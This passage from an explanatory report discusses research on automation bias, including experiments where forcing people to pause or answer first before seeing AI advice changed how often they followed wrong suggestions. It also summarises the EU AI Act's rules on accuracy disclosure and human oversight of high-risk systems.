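People who had to pause or ask for the suggestion followed wrong advice less often, but were no more accurate overall. Their accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong, but the figures imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The gain was much larger than the loss, so they became somewhat more selective about which advice to follow. But right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same responses would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points.

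With the forcing measures, people rated the system as more complex but did not find the task more difficult. Their trust in the system and their wish to use it were slightly lower, though these differences could be due to chance. Both ratings fell clearly among people who scored high on "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy thinking hard. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, these people were also the only ones who did clearly better when the AI was wrong. Forcing measures may therefore widen the gap between people who like effortful thinking and those who don't.

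Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. It also describes research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they got no explanation, and less still when they saw the complete solution. This fits the maze results, since a complete solution may give people more to check. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing measures made automation bias worse.

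Asking people to answer first may also make them too attached to their own answers, as perhaps happened with the German dermatologists. When people already reject too much advice, a measure that makes them slower to accept it is likely to do harm.

### Awareness in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and medical devices. Article 15 requires their makers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to describe known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Under Article 14, makers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

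The Act originally set these rules to start in August 2026 for areas such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so anyone who has to comply should check which dates now apply.

Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define what adequate human supervision involves. In their research agenda, Aroyo and colleagues call for teaching people to recognise when they trust a machine too much, but they don't test this. Such teaching had only limited success in Skitka's flight experiments, and flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after they had taken an AI course.

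People can also know that a system makes mistakes and still follow its wrong advice. In the first warning experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was closer to the true figure of 17% than either other group's, yet they followed the AI's wrong advice most often.

Awareness is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, though it is easy to provide. In the tissue experiment, a more specific notice about the one mix of cells that the AI always got wrong would have told people exactly when to ignore it. Article 13 requires makers to describe such weaknesses when they know of them, which could help users more than a general reminder that they might trust the system too much.
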